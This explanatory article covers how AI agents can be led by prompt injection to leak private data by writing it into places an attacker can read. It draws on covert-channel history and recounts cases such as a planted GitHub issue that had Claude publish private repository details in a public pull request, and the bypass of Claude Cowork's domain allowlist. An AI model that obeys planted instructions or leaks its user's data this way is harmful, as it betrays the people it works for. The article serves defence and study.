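# Write-then-read exfiltration: how AI agents leak data through comments, documents, database rows and file names

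## What write-then-read exfiltration is

In write-then-read exfiltration, an attacker gets an AI agent to copy private information into a place the attacker can already look at, such as a comment thread or a shared folder, and reads it there later. (Exfiltration is the security term for moving data to someone who has no right to it.) Many defences against data theft restrict where a computer may send things. They do little against this attack, because the agent only edits a page on a platform it uses every day and never sends the attacker anything. Security researchers have known the general technique since the 1970s as the covert storage channel, in which one program changes a stored value and another observes it. An agent makes the technique easier because it holds a person's access rights and may take instructions from almost any text it reads.

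### Agents, tools and planted instructions

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools, which are functions that do things like open a file, query a database or post a comment. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), the software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's working text, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the harness, and notes that it also supplies the credentials and applies any approvals. The model can reach files only through the harness, which somebody has logged in to an account, so the agent can see and change whatever that account can.

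Many of these connections now run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data sources and tools. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* explains that MCP saves people from copying and pasting between a Google Drive document, a Slack thread and a code editor. The agent now does that copying, and it can leak data in the same way, by copying it from one place to another. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, objected that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Many of those tools can access private data, and even more, often the same ones, can access places where a stranger can leave text.

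Text from strangers matters because of prompt injection, a term Willison coined in 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers who put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the model's answer as though a firm boundary separated the two. In the post's example, a candidate gets past a recruiter's CV-scoring tool by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to approve the application. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and only writes something that the system later processes.

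The planted text can sit in an email, a web page, a shared document or a comment on a GitHub issue, all routes listed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). The attacker doesn't need to be active when the text takes effect. In the usual case described in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), an agent working on a user's legitimate task consults an outside source, and the attacker can influence the agent only through that source.

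Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, where someone types database commands into a web form. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the input as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and data, because it uses everything in its prompt to predict the next token (a word or piece of one). David C therefore doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges can get to use its privileges on their behalf.

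Vendors have reported progress since then. In an August 2026 entry on the page *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which every injection attempt failed against three recent Claude models in the company's coding agent. He would like to believe the result but asks for more independent confirmation.

### The four steps of a leak

In a hypothetical case, a building firm is bidding to renovate a school, and its project manager keeps the bid figure, £4.2 million, in a confidential spreadsheet. She shares a Google Drive folder of site documents with an outside electrical contractor, who can edit them. She doesn't know that the contractor is also pricing work for a rival bidder. Her AI assistant has access to her whole Drive account.

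1. The agent takes in an instruction. On Monday at 16:40 the contractor adds a paragraph to the site notes, worded for an AI assistant, asking it to include the project's price in any summary. On Tuesday at 10:05 the manager asks her assistant to summarise the notes and save the summary beside them. The assistant reads the paragraph along with everything else.
2. The agent reads private data. At 10:06 it opens the bid spreadsheet, as the manager's account entitles it to.
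3. The agent writes the data to a shared surface, meaning any place the agent can change and another party can observe. At 10:07 it saves the summary, £4.2 million included, in the site folder.
4. The attacker reads the surface. On Wednesday at 08:30 the contractor opens the folder, as on any other morning, and finds the figure.

Nobody had to share the file on Tuesday because the manager had shared the folder weeks earlier. Google's *Share folders in Google Drive* explains that files added to a folder later inherit its permissions. The assistant did not need to contact the contractor, know who they were, or still be running on Wednesday.

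Security catalogues already describe this pattern. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry from MITRE, a US non-profit that classifies attack techniques, covers agents that carry data out by creating or modifying documents or by updating customer records. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, includes a tool that reads files followed by a tool that opens issues, and sensitive data written to logs that attackers later read. It also explains that such leaks are hard to detect because only the path of the data reveals them, while each operation looks legitimate. For example, the manager might well have asked for any one of the assistant's three actions on Tuesday morning.

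### What the leak requires

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* writes the requirements for exfiltration in general as a conjunction:

$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

Here $S$ is access to a secret, $T$ is the trigger that starts the behaviour, $A$ is authority to propose or carry out an action, $E$ is a permitted route for data to leave, and $R$ is an adversary able to receive or decode the result. The leak fails if any one of these is missing. Most of the exit routes the paper lists are transmissions, such as web requests, emails and DNS lookups (the queries that turn a site's name into an address). In a write-then-read leak, the authority to edit the shared surface is itself the exit route, so $A$ and $E$ are nearly the same.

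That leaves three conditions on access: the agent can read the data, it can change the surface, and the attacker can observe the change. A planted instruction is not required. An assistant that files the bid summary in the wrong folder by mistake exposes the figure just as thoroughly, and an injection only lets an outsider cause that mistake on purpose. All three conditions are facts about permissions, so an administrator can look them up without predicting how a model will respond to a cleverly worded paragraph.

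"Observe" is deliberately weaker than "read", because someone who can see only that a number has gone up has still learned something, and enough such changes can convey a message.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data. He advises people who assemble their own sets of tools never to combine all three, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model won't obey planted text. Many of his examples of external communication involve a web request, such as one to load an image, so a reader could easily but mistakenly conclude that an agent is safe once it can't make requests to unfamiliar addresses.

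Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes that gap in the wording. It builds on the trifecta and says that, within one session, an unsupervised agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and "change state or communicate externally". Editing a document changes state, so the building firm's assistant can do all three. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, removing its access to sensitive data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft. In a shared folder, limiting the assistant to trusted recipients would mean letting it write only where every reader is allowed to know the bid. Meta concedes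 that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

The phrase "change state" also covers writing a note in a private scratch file that no outsider will ever open, which may cause other problems but leaks nothing. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests, is more specific. It advises administrators of managed workspaces against enabling write actions, even in apps they trust, unless they can confirm that the side effect is "hidden from a malicious actor". It rates read actions in trusted apps as a lower exfiltration risk because they create no such side effect. Who can see the result of a write therefore matters even when outbound requests are limited.

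A single shared surface can supply two parts of the trifecta at once. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discusses a support ticket stored in a database. A customer can write in the ticket, so it exposes the agent to untrusted content. The customer can also read replies there, so the agent can leak data by adding a message to the ticket. Willison notes that a read-only database connection would remove that route. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a leak in which one package supplied all three parts of the trifecta and the data ended up in a public pull request (a proposed change to a code repository). People build comment threads and tickets to let outsiders both post and read replies. An attacker who can post there can therefore usually read what the agent writes back.

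### What "no network traffic" means

The building firm's assistant uses the network on Tuesday to save a file on Google's servers, and the contractor uses it on Wednesday to fetch that file. The firm's systems never connect to any machine the contractor runs. People sometimes describe these leaks as involving no network traffic, which is true only in this narrow sense.

Egress control, which restricts the network destinations a system may contact, therefore allows the request, because it checks the address and the address is Google's. This problem is older than agents. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) notes that a company's firewall rules may already permit traffic to popular web services, and that encryption further helps hide the intruder's activity. MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) describes intruders who move data to another account with the same cloud provider,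 where defenders watching for large transfers to the outside may miss it. Agents can do the same. In January 2026 Willison reported how the security firm PromptArmor bypassed the list of permitted domains in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent. Anthropic's own service was on the list, so the planted instructions had the agent upload files there with the attacker's account key, for the attacker to collect later.

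Measuring network traffic can miss the same leaks. *Silent Egress* (2026) judged leaks by observed network traffic instead of the model's written answers, and found that checking the answers misses data that leaves through tool calls. This method works well for an agent that contacts an attacker's server, but it would probably miss a leak through a file saved to an approved platform unless the tester also checked who could open the file.

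The following table shows what each party could find in the invented case, assuming the assistant runs on the manager's office laptop. The log entries come from Google's *Drive log events*.

| Time | At the firm's firewall | In the Drive audit log | To the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:40, contractor edits the notes | Nothing | An edit by the contractor's account | Their own edit |
| Tuesday 10:05 to 10:06, assistant opens the notes and the spreadsheet | Encrypted traffic to Google | "Item content accessed" events, with the assistant's app name | Nothing |
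| Tuesday 10:07, assistant saves the summary | Encrypted traffic to Google | A new file, its title, and visibility "Shared externally" | A new file in the folder |
| Wednesday 08:30, contractor opens the summary | Nothing | A view by the contractor's account, with no IP address | The bid figure |

If the assistant runs on its vendor's servers instead, even Tuesday's traffic to Google bypasses the firm's firewall. The audit log gives much better evidence, but it doesn't hold the text of the summary, so no entry shows that the figure moved from the spreadsheet to the site folder. If the manager had opened the folder to anyone with the link, a contractor who wasn't signed in could also have viewed the summary without leaving an entry, because Google logs such visitors' edits and downloads but not their views. The agent's own records could show how the figure moved. David C recommends keeping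 enough of them to spot suspicious activity, possibly the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. For the building firm, those would show the contractor's paragraph in the model's input and the bid figure in its output.

### Surfaces an agent can write to

A shared folder is one kind of surface, and surfaces differ in how many people can write to them and how many can read them.

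| Surface | Who can usually write | Who can usually read |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a public code repository | Any signed-in user of the platform | Anyone |
| Document in a shared folder | People with editing rights | Everyone with access to the folder, including people added later |
| Database row | Accounts that the database's rules allow; an agent with an administrator's key may write anywhere | Users whose permissions cover the row, such as the customer who filed a ticket |
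| File name | Anyone who can add or rename files | Anyone who can list the folder, and administrators who read its logs |
| Counter, such as a number of downloads | Nobody directly; anyone whose actions the platform counts | Anyone who can see the page that displays it |

Comments on public repositories are the most open channel. IMAP SDC's *GitHub Access & Permissions Guide*, written for contributors to one project, confirms that any GitHub user can open issues and comment on them in its public repositories without an invitation. Inside an organisation, even the lowest role, Read, can open issues, according to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*. The term "read access" can therefore mislead, because people who have it can still write text that an agent may read.

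Documents have a narrower audience, but that audience can change. When someone shares a Drive folder with a chat group, Google also gives access to people who join the group later. A summary that was safe when the agent saved it may have a new reader a month afterwards.

Download counters are an unusual channel because an agent changes them by downloading something, which most permission systems treat as reading. Removing an agent's write access stops it from leaking data through comments, documents, database rows and file names, but may not stop it from using the counter.

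## Storage channels and the rule against writing down, 1973 to 1993

In the early 1970s, many people shared one large computer and ran programs written by strangers. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give such a program confidential data and be sure that it wouldn't pass the data to its owner. Access control could keep the program away from files the customer hadn't handed over, but it couldn't stop the program from leaking the files he had. Lampson noted that a customer who gets wrong answers can show them when he claims his money back. A leak usually leaves him no such evidence.

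Lampson listed seven ways for the program to get data out. It can keep the data and return it when its owner next calls it. It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory for him to collect later, which is how the site folder worked for the electrical contractor. It can also write the data to a temporary file that the owner reads before it is deleted, or send a message to another program the owner controls. The last three ways are harder to spot. The program can encode data in the amount on the bill, which the owner gets a copy of, in whether a file is locked, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which a second program can detect as slowness.

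To stop these leaks, Lampson first required that a confined program keep nothing between one call and the next. Forbidding the program to call any other program would then be enough to confine it. He named this rule total isolation but dismissed it as impractical, because even opening a file is a call to the supervisor (the operating system). His more practical rule lets a confined program call others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every channel it offers. To limit leaks through the bill and the machine load, Lampson proposed that the customer fix the values in advance and that the supervisor hold the program to them, slowing it down if necessary. He thought stored data would be fairly easy to protect once the designers had listed every kind of storage the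 supervisor kept, but making that list was hard.

### Storage, timing and side channels

The meaning of "covert" has changed since 1973. Lampson used the word only for channels not meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine, and put storage in a separate class. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for secure computers (the Orange Book), counts both as covert. It distinguishes storage channels, which work through a stored value, from timing channels, in which one process (a running program) changes how quickly the system responds to another.

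Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) also distinguishes overt channels from covert ones. An overt channel uses something people normally regard as a container for data, such as a file or a buffer, while a covert channel uses something else, such as a file lock or the passage of time.

| What carries the information | Lampson's class | Kemmerer's class |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a file or comment | Storage | Overt |
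| Whether a file is locked | Storage | Covert storage |
| Load on the machine | Covert | Covert timing |

A comment that leaks data is therefore a storage channel in Lampson's sense but an overt channel in Kemmerer's, because people write comments for others to read and access rules control who may write and read them. The term "covert storage channel" fits better when an agent signals through a lock or a counter.

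Timing channels can be surprisingly quick. In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalls telling Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, in about 1976 that they were too slow and noisy to matter on Multics, a time-sharing system with strict security controls. A few days later, Mullen showed him two processes on a busy machine at MIT. When Van Vleck typed a phrase into one, the other printed it seconds later, with an occasional X for a lost letter. The sender signalled by reading or not reading certain pages of a public file. The receiver then timed its own reads of the same pages, which arrived sooner if the sender had just read them because they were already in memory.

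Covert channels need a sender that cooperates with the receiver, although Kemmerer points out that the sender may be a malicious program whose user knows nothing about it. In a side channel, the computer leaks information through its ordinary operation, without a cooperating sender. *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* gives the examples of radio emissions and screen light reflected off a wall.

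### The star-property

Most everyday permissions, including those on the building firm's Drive folder, are discretionary, meaning that a person with access to something can decide to pass it on. They are vulnerable to a Trojan horse, a program that does a job for its user while secretly working for someone else. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains that under such permissions the operating system can't determine whether a program is releasing information as its user wishes. The guide concludes that there is little point in looking for covert channels under these permissions, because the Trojan horse can leak information through ordinary files and messages.

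The alternative is mandatory access control, in which the system compares labels on programs and data and users can't overrule the result. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known version at MITRE. Their *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) set out a general mathematical model of a secure computer, and they found the rule against writing down when they extended the model to treat reading and writing separately.

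A security level in the model is a pair $(c, K)$, where $c$ is a classification such as Confidential or Secret and $K$ is a set of categories such as personnel or finance. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories:

$$(c_1, K_1) \succeq (c_2, K_2) \iff c_1 \geq c_2 \ \text{ and } \ K_1 \supseteq K_2$$

Let $\lambda(s)$ be the level at which a subject $s$ (a running program) currently works, and $\lambda(o)$ the level of an object $o$ (a file, say). In simplified form, the two mandatory rules are:

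$$s \text{ may read } o \ \text{ only if } \ \lambda(s) \succeq \lambda(o)$$

$$s \text{ may write } o \ \text{ only if } \ \lambda(o) \succeq \lambda(s)$$

The first rule is the simple security property, or "no read up". The second is the star-property, or "no write down". A program that both reads and writes a file must satisfy both rules, so it has to run at exactly the file's level. A third rule adds the ordinary discretionary permissions.

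Suppose a program running at (Confidential, {personnel}) has read the personnel files. It tries to add a line to a disciplinary register at (Secret, {personnel}). Secret is higher than Confidential and the categories match, so the system permits the write if the discretionary permissions also allow it. The program then tries to add a line to the telephone directory, which is Unclassified and has no categories. The system refuses because the directory's level doesn't dominate the program's. It would refuse even if the line only corrected an extension number, because it compares levels without examining the text. It would also refuse a write to a ledger at (Secret, {finance}), despite the higher classification, because the ledger lacks the personnel category.

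The star-property is meant to stop Trojan horses. It can't stop a spy with clearance, who, as Van Vleck observes, can memorise a secret and type it into an unclassified file later. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* likewise notes that malicious users with high clearances do not need covert channels. The rule protects an honest user whose program serves someone else's purposes, which is also the building firm's problem.

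In 1976 Dorothy Denning generalised the idea in her lattice model, which follows information through individual steps of a program. The model needs a set of security classes, an ordering of which class may flow to which, and a way to combine any two classes into the lowest class that dominates both. With the levels above, the combination (the join) is

$$(c_1, K_1) \sqcup (c_2, K_2) = (\max(c_1, c_2),\ K_1 \cup K_2)$$

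A report that draws on a Confidential personnel file and a Secret finance file therefore belongs at (Secret, {personnel, finance}). Recent reader-set checks for agents use the same kind of ordering, with sets of permitted readers as the classes. Information can also flow without being copied. In an example from the Center's guide, a program sets $w$ to one value if $v$ equals some number and to a different value otherwise, so anyone who sees $w$ learns something about $v$. The guide credits Denning and Jonathan Millen with first defining illegal flows.

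### Finding channels with a matrix

Labels protect only the things that carry them. In one channel from the Center's guide, a user working at a low level creates a directory and assigns it a higher level. A high-level process then either puts a file in the directory or leaves it empty. The low-level user tries to delete the directory, which Unix refuses to do unless it is empty, so whether the deletion succeeds conveys one bit. The high-level process has written only at its own level, and the low-level user has read nothing except an error message. The channel didn't exist on Multics, which let users delete a directory along with its contents. The guide describes changing Unix to match as undesirable, because existing programs may depend on the refusal.

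Kemmerer wanted a systematic way to find such things. According to him, a storage channel requires at least the following:

1. The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
2. The sender can force the attribute to change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. Something starts the communication and keeps its steps in order.

The fourth condition takes extra work to meet when the attribute holds only one bit. In the file-lock example, Lampson used three files: one for the bit, one to announce that a bit was ready, and one to confirm that the receiver had it. A comment doesn't require these signals because it holds the whole message and stays in place until the attacker reads it.

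To check the other conditions, Kemmerer drew up a matrix with a row for each attribute and a column for each operation. He entered R where the operation's result depends on the attribute (a reference) and M where the operation modifies the attribute. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a University of Texas lecture, builds a matrix of this kind for a file's existence, size and security level. The matrix below covers a file's contents, name, existence and lock in an invented system.

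Programs in this system refer to each file by a fixed number. Creating a file fails if its number is taken, and operations on a missing file fail. Writing, renaming, deleting and locking also fail while another program holds the file's lock. Listing shows every file's number and name. Creating a file sets all four attributes, and deleting it clears them.

| Attribute | Create | Write | Read | Rename | List | Delete | Lock or unlock |
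|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | M | M | R | | | M | |
| Name | M | | | M | R | M | |
| Existence | R, M | R | R | R | R | R, M | R |
| Lock | M | R | | R | | R, M | R, M |

Every row has both an M and an R, so each attribute can carry information if the sender may use one of the M operations and the receiver one of the R operations. Access control on the file's text governs the first row but may not govern the other three. A sender could spell out a short message in the file's name, or send a single bit by creating or locking the file. In Lampson's version of the lock channel, opening a file to read it also locks it, so a program with no write access can still send information. Such a program can also send information through a download counter, because each download raises the count.

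Kemmerer then adds the indirect references. Listing files shows their names, and a locked file can't be renamed. Someone who can only list files might therefore learn that a file was locked because its name hadn't changed, so an R also goes in the Lock row of the List column. The analyst repeats this step until no new entries appear, then discards channels that are already legal, carry nothing useful or connect a process only to itself. Somebody then has to work out a realistic way to use each remaining channel, which Kemmerer says takes "imagination and insight".

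The matrix omits any operation that is missing from the description of the system. The National Computer Security Center compared a matrix based on the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix. The manuals left out about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Automated flow analysis has the opposite problem of reporting too many flows. When analysts applied it to a secure system called SCOMP, it reported 68 flows that they couldn't prove safe, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. A more precise method took two programmer-years on Secure Xenix.

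### How fast a leak the Orange Book allowed

It was impractical for designers to remove every channel they found, so *A Guideline on Covert Channels* ranked channels by bandwidth, the number of bits they can carry per second.

| Maximum rate | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | "High"; a system that handles classified data shouldn't contain such a channel |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Not always practical to eliminate; the system should be able to audit its use |
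| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, but the system should still be able to audit its use |
| Below 0.1 bits per second | Acceptable in most settings, with no audit needed |

The figure of 100 was the approximate speed of many computer terminals at the time, and the guideline's rationale was that a computer that could leak data that fast shouldn't be called secure. Ten years later, the Center acknowledged in its guide that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1, and used two examples to show why a single limit can't suit every system. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can carry a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes, which is disastrous if the key stays in use for eight hours. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system. A channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable on a system that holds 10,000 satellite images of crops,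 since it would leak only about 18 of them in an hour.

The building firm's bid is much smaller than either. Any whole number of pounds below ten million fits in 24 bits, so even a channel at 0.1 bits per second could send it in four minutes. Bandwidth limits make sense against a process that has to leak a large file one bit at a time. They offer little protection for a price or a password, and none against a comment that contains the entire secret.

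The guide describes three ways to handle a channel: eliminate it, slow it down, or record its use to deter people from trying it. Slowing it down can be easy. Many systems numbered new processes in sequence, so one program could signal to another by starting a process or not, at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduces that rate to almost nothing. Auditing is less dependable. The Orange Book required only that a system be able to audit, and the sender can encrypt the data first, so the log generally can't show what leaked. Legitimate programs also constantly use the same operations that carry the signal.

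### The confused deputy

Lampson's customer suspects the program itself, whereas Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a non-malicious program, a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

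Although the compiler had permission to write to the billing file and the user did not, that permission was meant only for recording the compiler's own statistics, and the compiler could not specify which of its permissions it was using for each write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and a user without permission to write to the billing file would have no token for it.

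The star-property wouldn't have solved Hardy's problem, because it restricts where secrets can go but does little to control who may damage a file. The building firm's assistant combines Hardy's problem with Lampson's, since an outsider misdirects an honest program and the program then leaks data.

### Why no write-down needed exceptions

The star-property would have stopped that leak if the bid and the site folder had carried the right labels. It would also have stopped a lot of ordinary work. A user working at Secret can read an unclassified question but can't send an unclassified reply, not even an acknowledgement, because that would be a write down.

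The restrictions also accumulate. Suppose a program starts out Unclassified and the system raises its level as it reads. After reading the telephone directory, it can still write anywhere. After reading the Confidential personnel files, it can write only where the personnel category applies, and after reading a Secret finance file, only to places at (Secret, {personnel, finance}) or above, which few people can read. If the program then counts the staff, the system won't let it publish the total, although the number may be harmless. Each file can raise the level, and the rules never lower it. Fixing the level in advance doesn't help much, because the program must then start at the highest level it will need.

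Real systems therefore needed some people or programs with permission to break the rule. The later version of the Bell-LaPadula model for Multics applied the star-property only to untrusted subjects. A trusted program could write down, for example to declassify a document after an officer had approved its release. Van Vleck wanted to go further. He thought it inconsistent to forbid writing down through storage when timing channels allowed some of it anyway, and proposed letting users at each level run only programs certified as free of Trojan horses. Such a check covers the program's code, so it would have passed Hardy's compiler, which contained no Trojan horse but still overwrote the billing file because a user named it. A trusted release program would likewise be a confused deputy, with permission to write down, if a low-level user could choose which document it published.

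## From image links to a public pull request, 2023 to May 2025

In 2023 security researchers began to show that chatbots could leak private data. In the best-known early cases, the data left in a web request, usually for an image. Chat windows display Markdown, a notation that can embed an image by its web address, and the user's browser fetches the image as soon as the reply appears. An attacker could plant instructions for the model to write an image address that pointed to the attacker's server and had a piece of the conversation added to the end. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent that piece to the attacker.

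*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) credits Roman Samoilenko with the idea. Samoilenko used a single-pixel image, and his instructions reached ChatGPT through a website that added them to any text the user copied from it. *Bing Chat*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, covers a similar attack on Microsoft's chatbot, in which the instructions were in a web page that the user had open while chatting. An attacker who could place a comment or an advertisement on the page could steal whatever else it showed.

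The companies could fix this because they controlled what their chat windows loaded. In June 2023, about ten weeks after the blog's author reported the problem, Microsoft restricted Bing Chat to images from a few of its own addresses. In July Anthropic stopped Claude from loading an image until the user clicked on it, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Amazon prevented Q, its assistant for businesses, from producing links at all, as Willison reported in January 2024. GitHub later blocked images from untrusted domains in Copilot Chat, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, which also lists five other products with the same flaw.

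OpenAI waited until December 2023 and chose a weaker fix. ChatGPT's web page began checking with an OpenAI server that each image address was safe before loading it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a quick test of 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, of which nine passed the check. The tester then leaked the word "hi" with one request per letter. This is slow, but with nine usable addresses, each image can carry about 3.2 bits, so in principle eight images could leak the building firm's bid.

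Lists of approved domains have also failed when they included unsafe domains. Willison pointed out that the default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can set up a page and see the requests it receives. People have continued to find leaks through web requests, and in 2026 Willison recorded a new one in Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

Even perfect versions of these fixes would not stop an agent from writing data to an approved platform, as the building firm's assistant did on Google Drive. A company could block every image, remove every link and approve only GitHub's domain, and the agent could still leak data in a GitHub comment.

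An early sign of this came in 2023, when Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* demonstrated an attack on Chat with Code, a ChatGPT plugin that could act on a user's GitHub account. A malicious web page got ChatGPT to make all of the user's private repositories public, which exposed the code without the plugin having to copy it. OpenAI removed the plugin for acting without asking the user to confirm, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. Other connections to GitHub could still act with a user's full access.

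### The Pacman repository

On 26 May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, about the leak that Willison discussed as an example of the lethal trifecta. The leak involved GitHub's official MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools for reading and changing repositories. Three days earlier, Willison (2025) had written about a leak of private source code from the chatbot of GitLab, a rival platform. The GitLab leak used an image address, so blocking outside images would have closed that route, whereas Invariant's leak used only GitHub's own features.

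The researchers set up a test account with a public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones, which held personal projects and sensitive information about the account's owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, running the model Claude 4 Opus. The leak went as follows:

1. An outsider opened an issue in the Pacman repository. It posed as a suggestion to give the game's author more credit in the README, the file that introduces a project, and asked for information from the author's other repositories.
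2. The owner asked Claude to look at the open issues in the Pacman repository.
3. Claude went through the issues, reached the planted one and read the private repositories.
4. Claude opened a pull request in the Pacman repository that added what it had found to the README. The text named private projects, including one called Jupiter Star, and gave the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.
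5. The outsider, or anyone else, could read the pull request.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that anyone can see a pull request in a public repository before it is merged. A maintainer who spotted the salary during review and rejected the change would have been too late to prevent the leak.

Invariant published the full record of one successful run and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the leak was possible but not how often it would work. Invariant also wrote that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, but did not name them. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user could have stopped the attack, although Invariant noted that many users approve every call in advance.

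### The permissions behind each step

Software usually logs in to GitHub with a token, a string used in place of a password. The older kind, the classic personal access token, carries broad permissions called scopes. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists what each scope allows, and the `repo` scope alone would have been enough for everything Claude did.

| Step | What it requires | Who allows it |
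|---|---|---|
| Outsider opens the issue | Any GitHub account | GitHub's rules for public repositories |
| Agent reads the issue | Any token, even one with no scopes | GitHub's rules for public repositories |
| Agent reads the private repositories | `repo` | The owner, by creating the token |
| Agent opens the pull request | `repo` or `public_repo` | The owner, by creating the token |
| Outsider reads the pull request | Nothing | The owner, by making the repository public |

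The `repo` scope gives full access to public and private repositories, and no listed scope allows reading private code without also allowing changes. An owner who only wants an assistant to read her private projects therefore also lets it write to her public ones. The installation notes for GitHub's MCP server advise users to grant only the permissions they need and list `repo` as one of them. With the narrower `public_repo` scope, Claude could have read the planted issue and opened the pull request, but it couldn't have read the private repositories.

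### Whether GitHub could patch the server

Invariant held that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub alone couldn't resolve the problem by changing it. The server received requests to list issues, read files and open a pull request, all with a valid token whose owner was allowed to do these things. It couldn't distinguish requests that reflected the owner's wishes from those that came from the planted issue, because the model had mixed the two before the requests arrived. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with the billing file. Invariant concluded that the defence belongs in the system around the agent, where the whole sequence is visible, and that the weakness affects any agent connected to the server, whichever model it uses. However, such an agent leaks data only if its model follows the instructions in the issue.

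The claim about patches was somewhat too strong. A server can't determine what the owner intends, but it can withhold a stranger's text or ask for confirmation before it writes anything in public. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suggested the second option. GitHub changed the server over the following months, and the Pacman case is a good test of what it added.

In August 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that the server would scan what an agent sends to public repositories and block secrets such as tokens, keys and credentials. These have recognisable formats, but a project name, a salary and a plan to emigrate look like ordinary prose, so the scan would probably have let the pull request through.

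In December GitHub (2025) added two defences against planted instructions. The first, which is on by default, strips out hidden text such as invisible characters. It wouldn't have helped here, because the text of the Pacman issue was visible. The second, an optional lockdown mode, withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories if they were written by people without permission to push (change the code directly). An outsider wrote the Pacman issue, so lockdown mode would have kept Claude from opening it. However, GitHub's announcement doesn't mention the tool that lists issues, which would need the same filter.

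Lockdown mode is therefore a server-side change that could have stopped this attack. It removes the untrusted text but leaves the agent able to read private repositories and write in public ones, so instructions from a web page or a collaborator's stolen account could still cause the same leak. Lockdown mode also removes much of the reason to ask an agent about issues, since outsiders write many of the useful ones. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* made this objection in 2025, when the filter was only a proposal, and called it "an interesting but crude solution".

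Lockdown mode suits people who maintain their own repositories. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test on a repository where the tester had no special rights. The server refused an outsider's issue, as intended, but it also refused one by an apparent collaborator. It returned an error because the tester's token wasn't allowed to look up the author's permissions.

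### Limiting the token

Invariant recommended limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Two and a half years earlier, GitHub (2022) had introduced fine-grained personal access tokens, which let their owners limit access to chosen repositories and set separate permissions for each kind of action.

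Giving Claude a token for the Pacman repository alone works very well in this case. Claude can still read the issue and follow its instructions, but GitHub denies its request for the first private repository. Claude might then open a pull request about the author containing only information that was already public.

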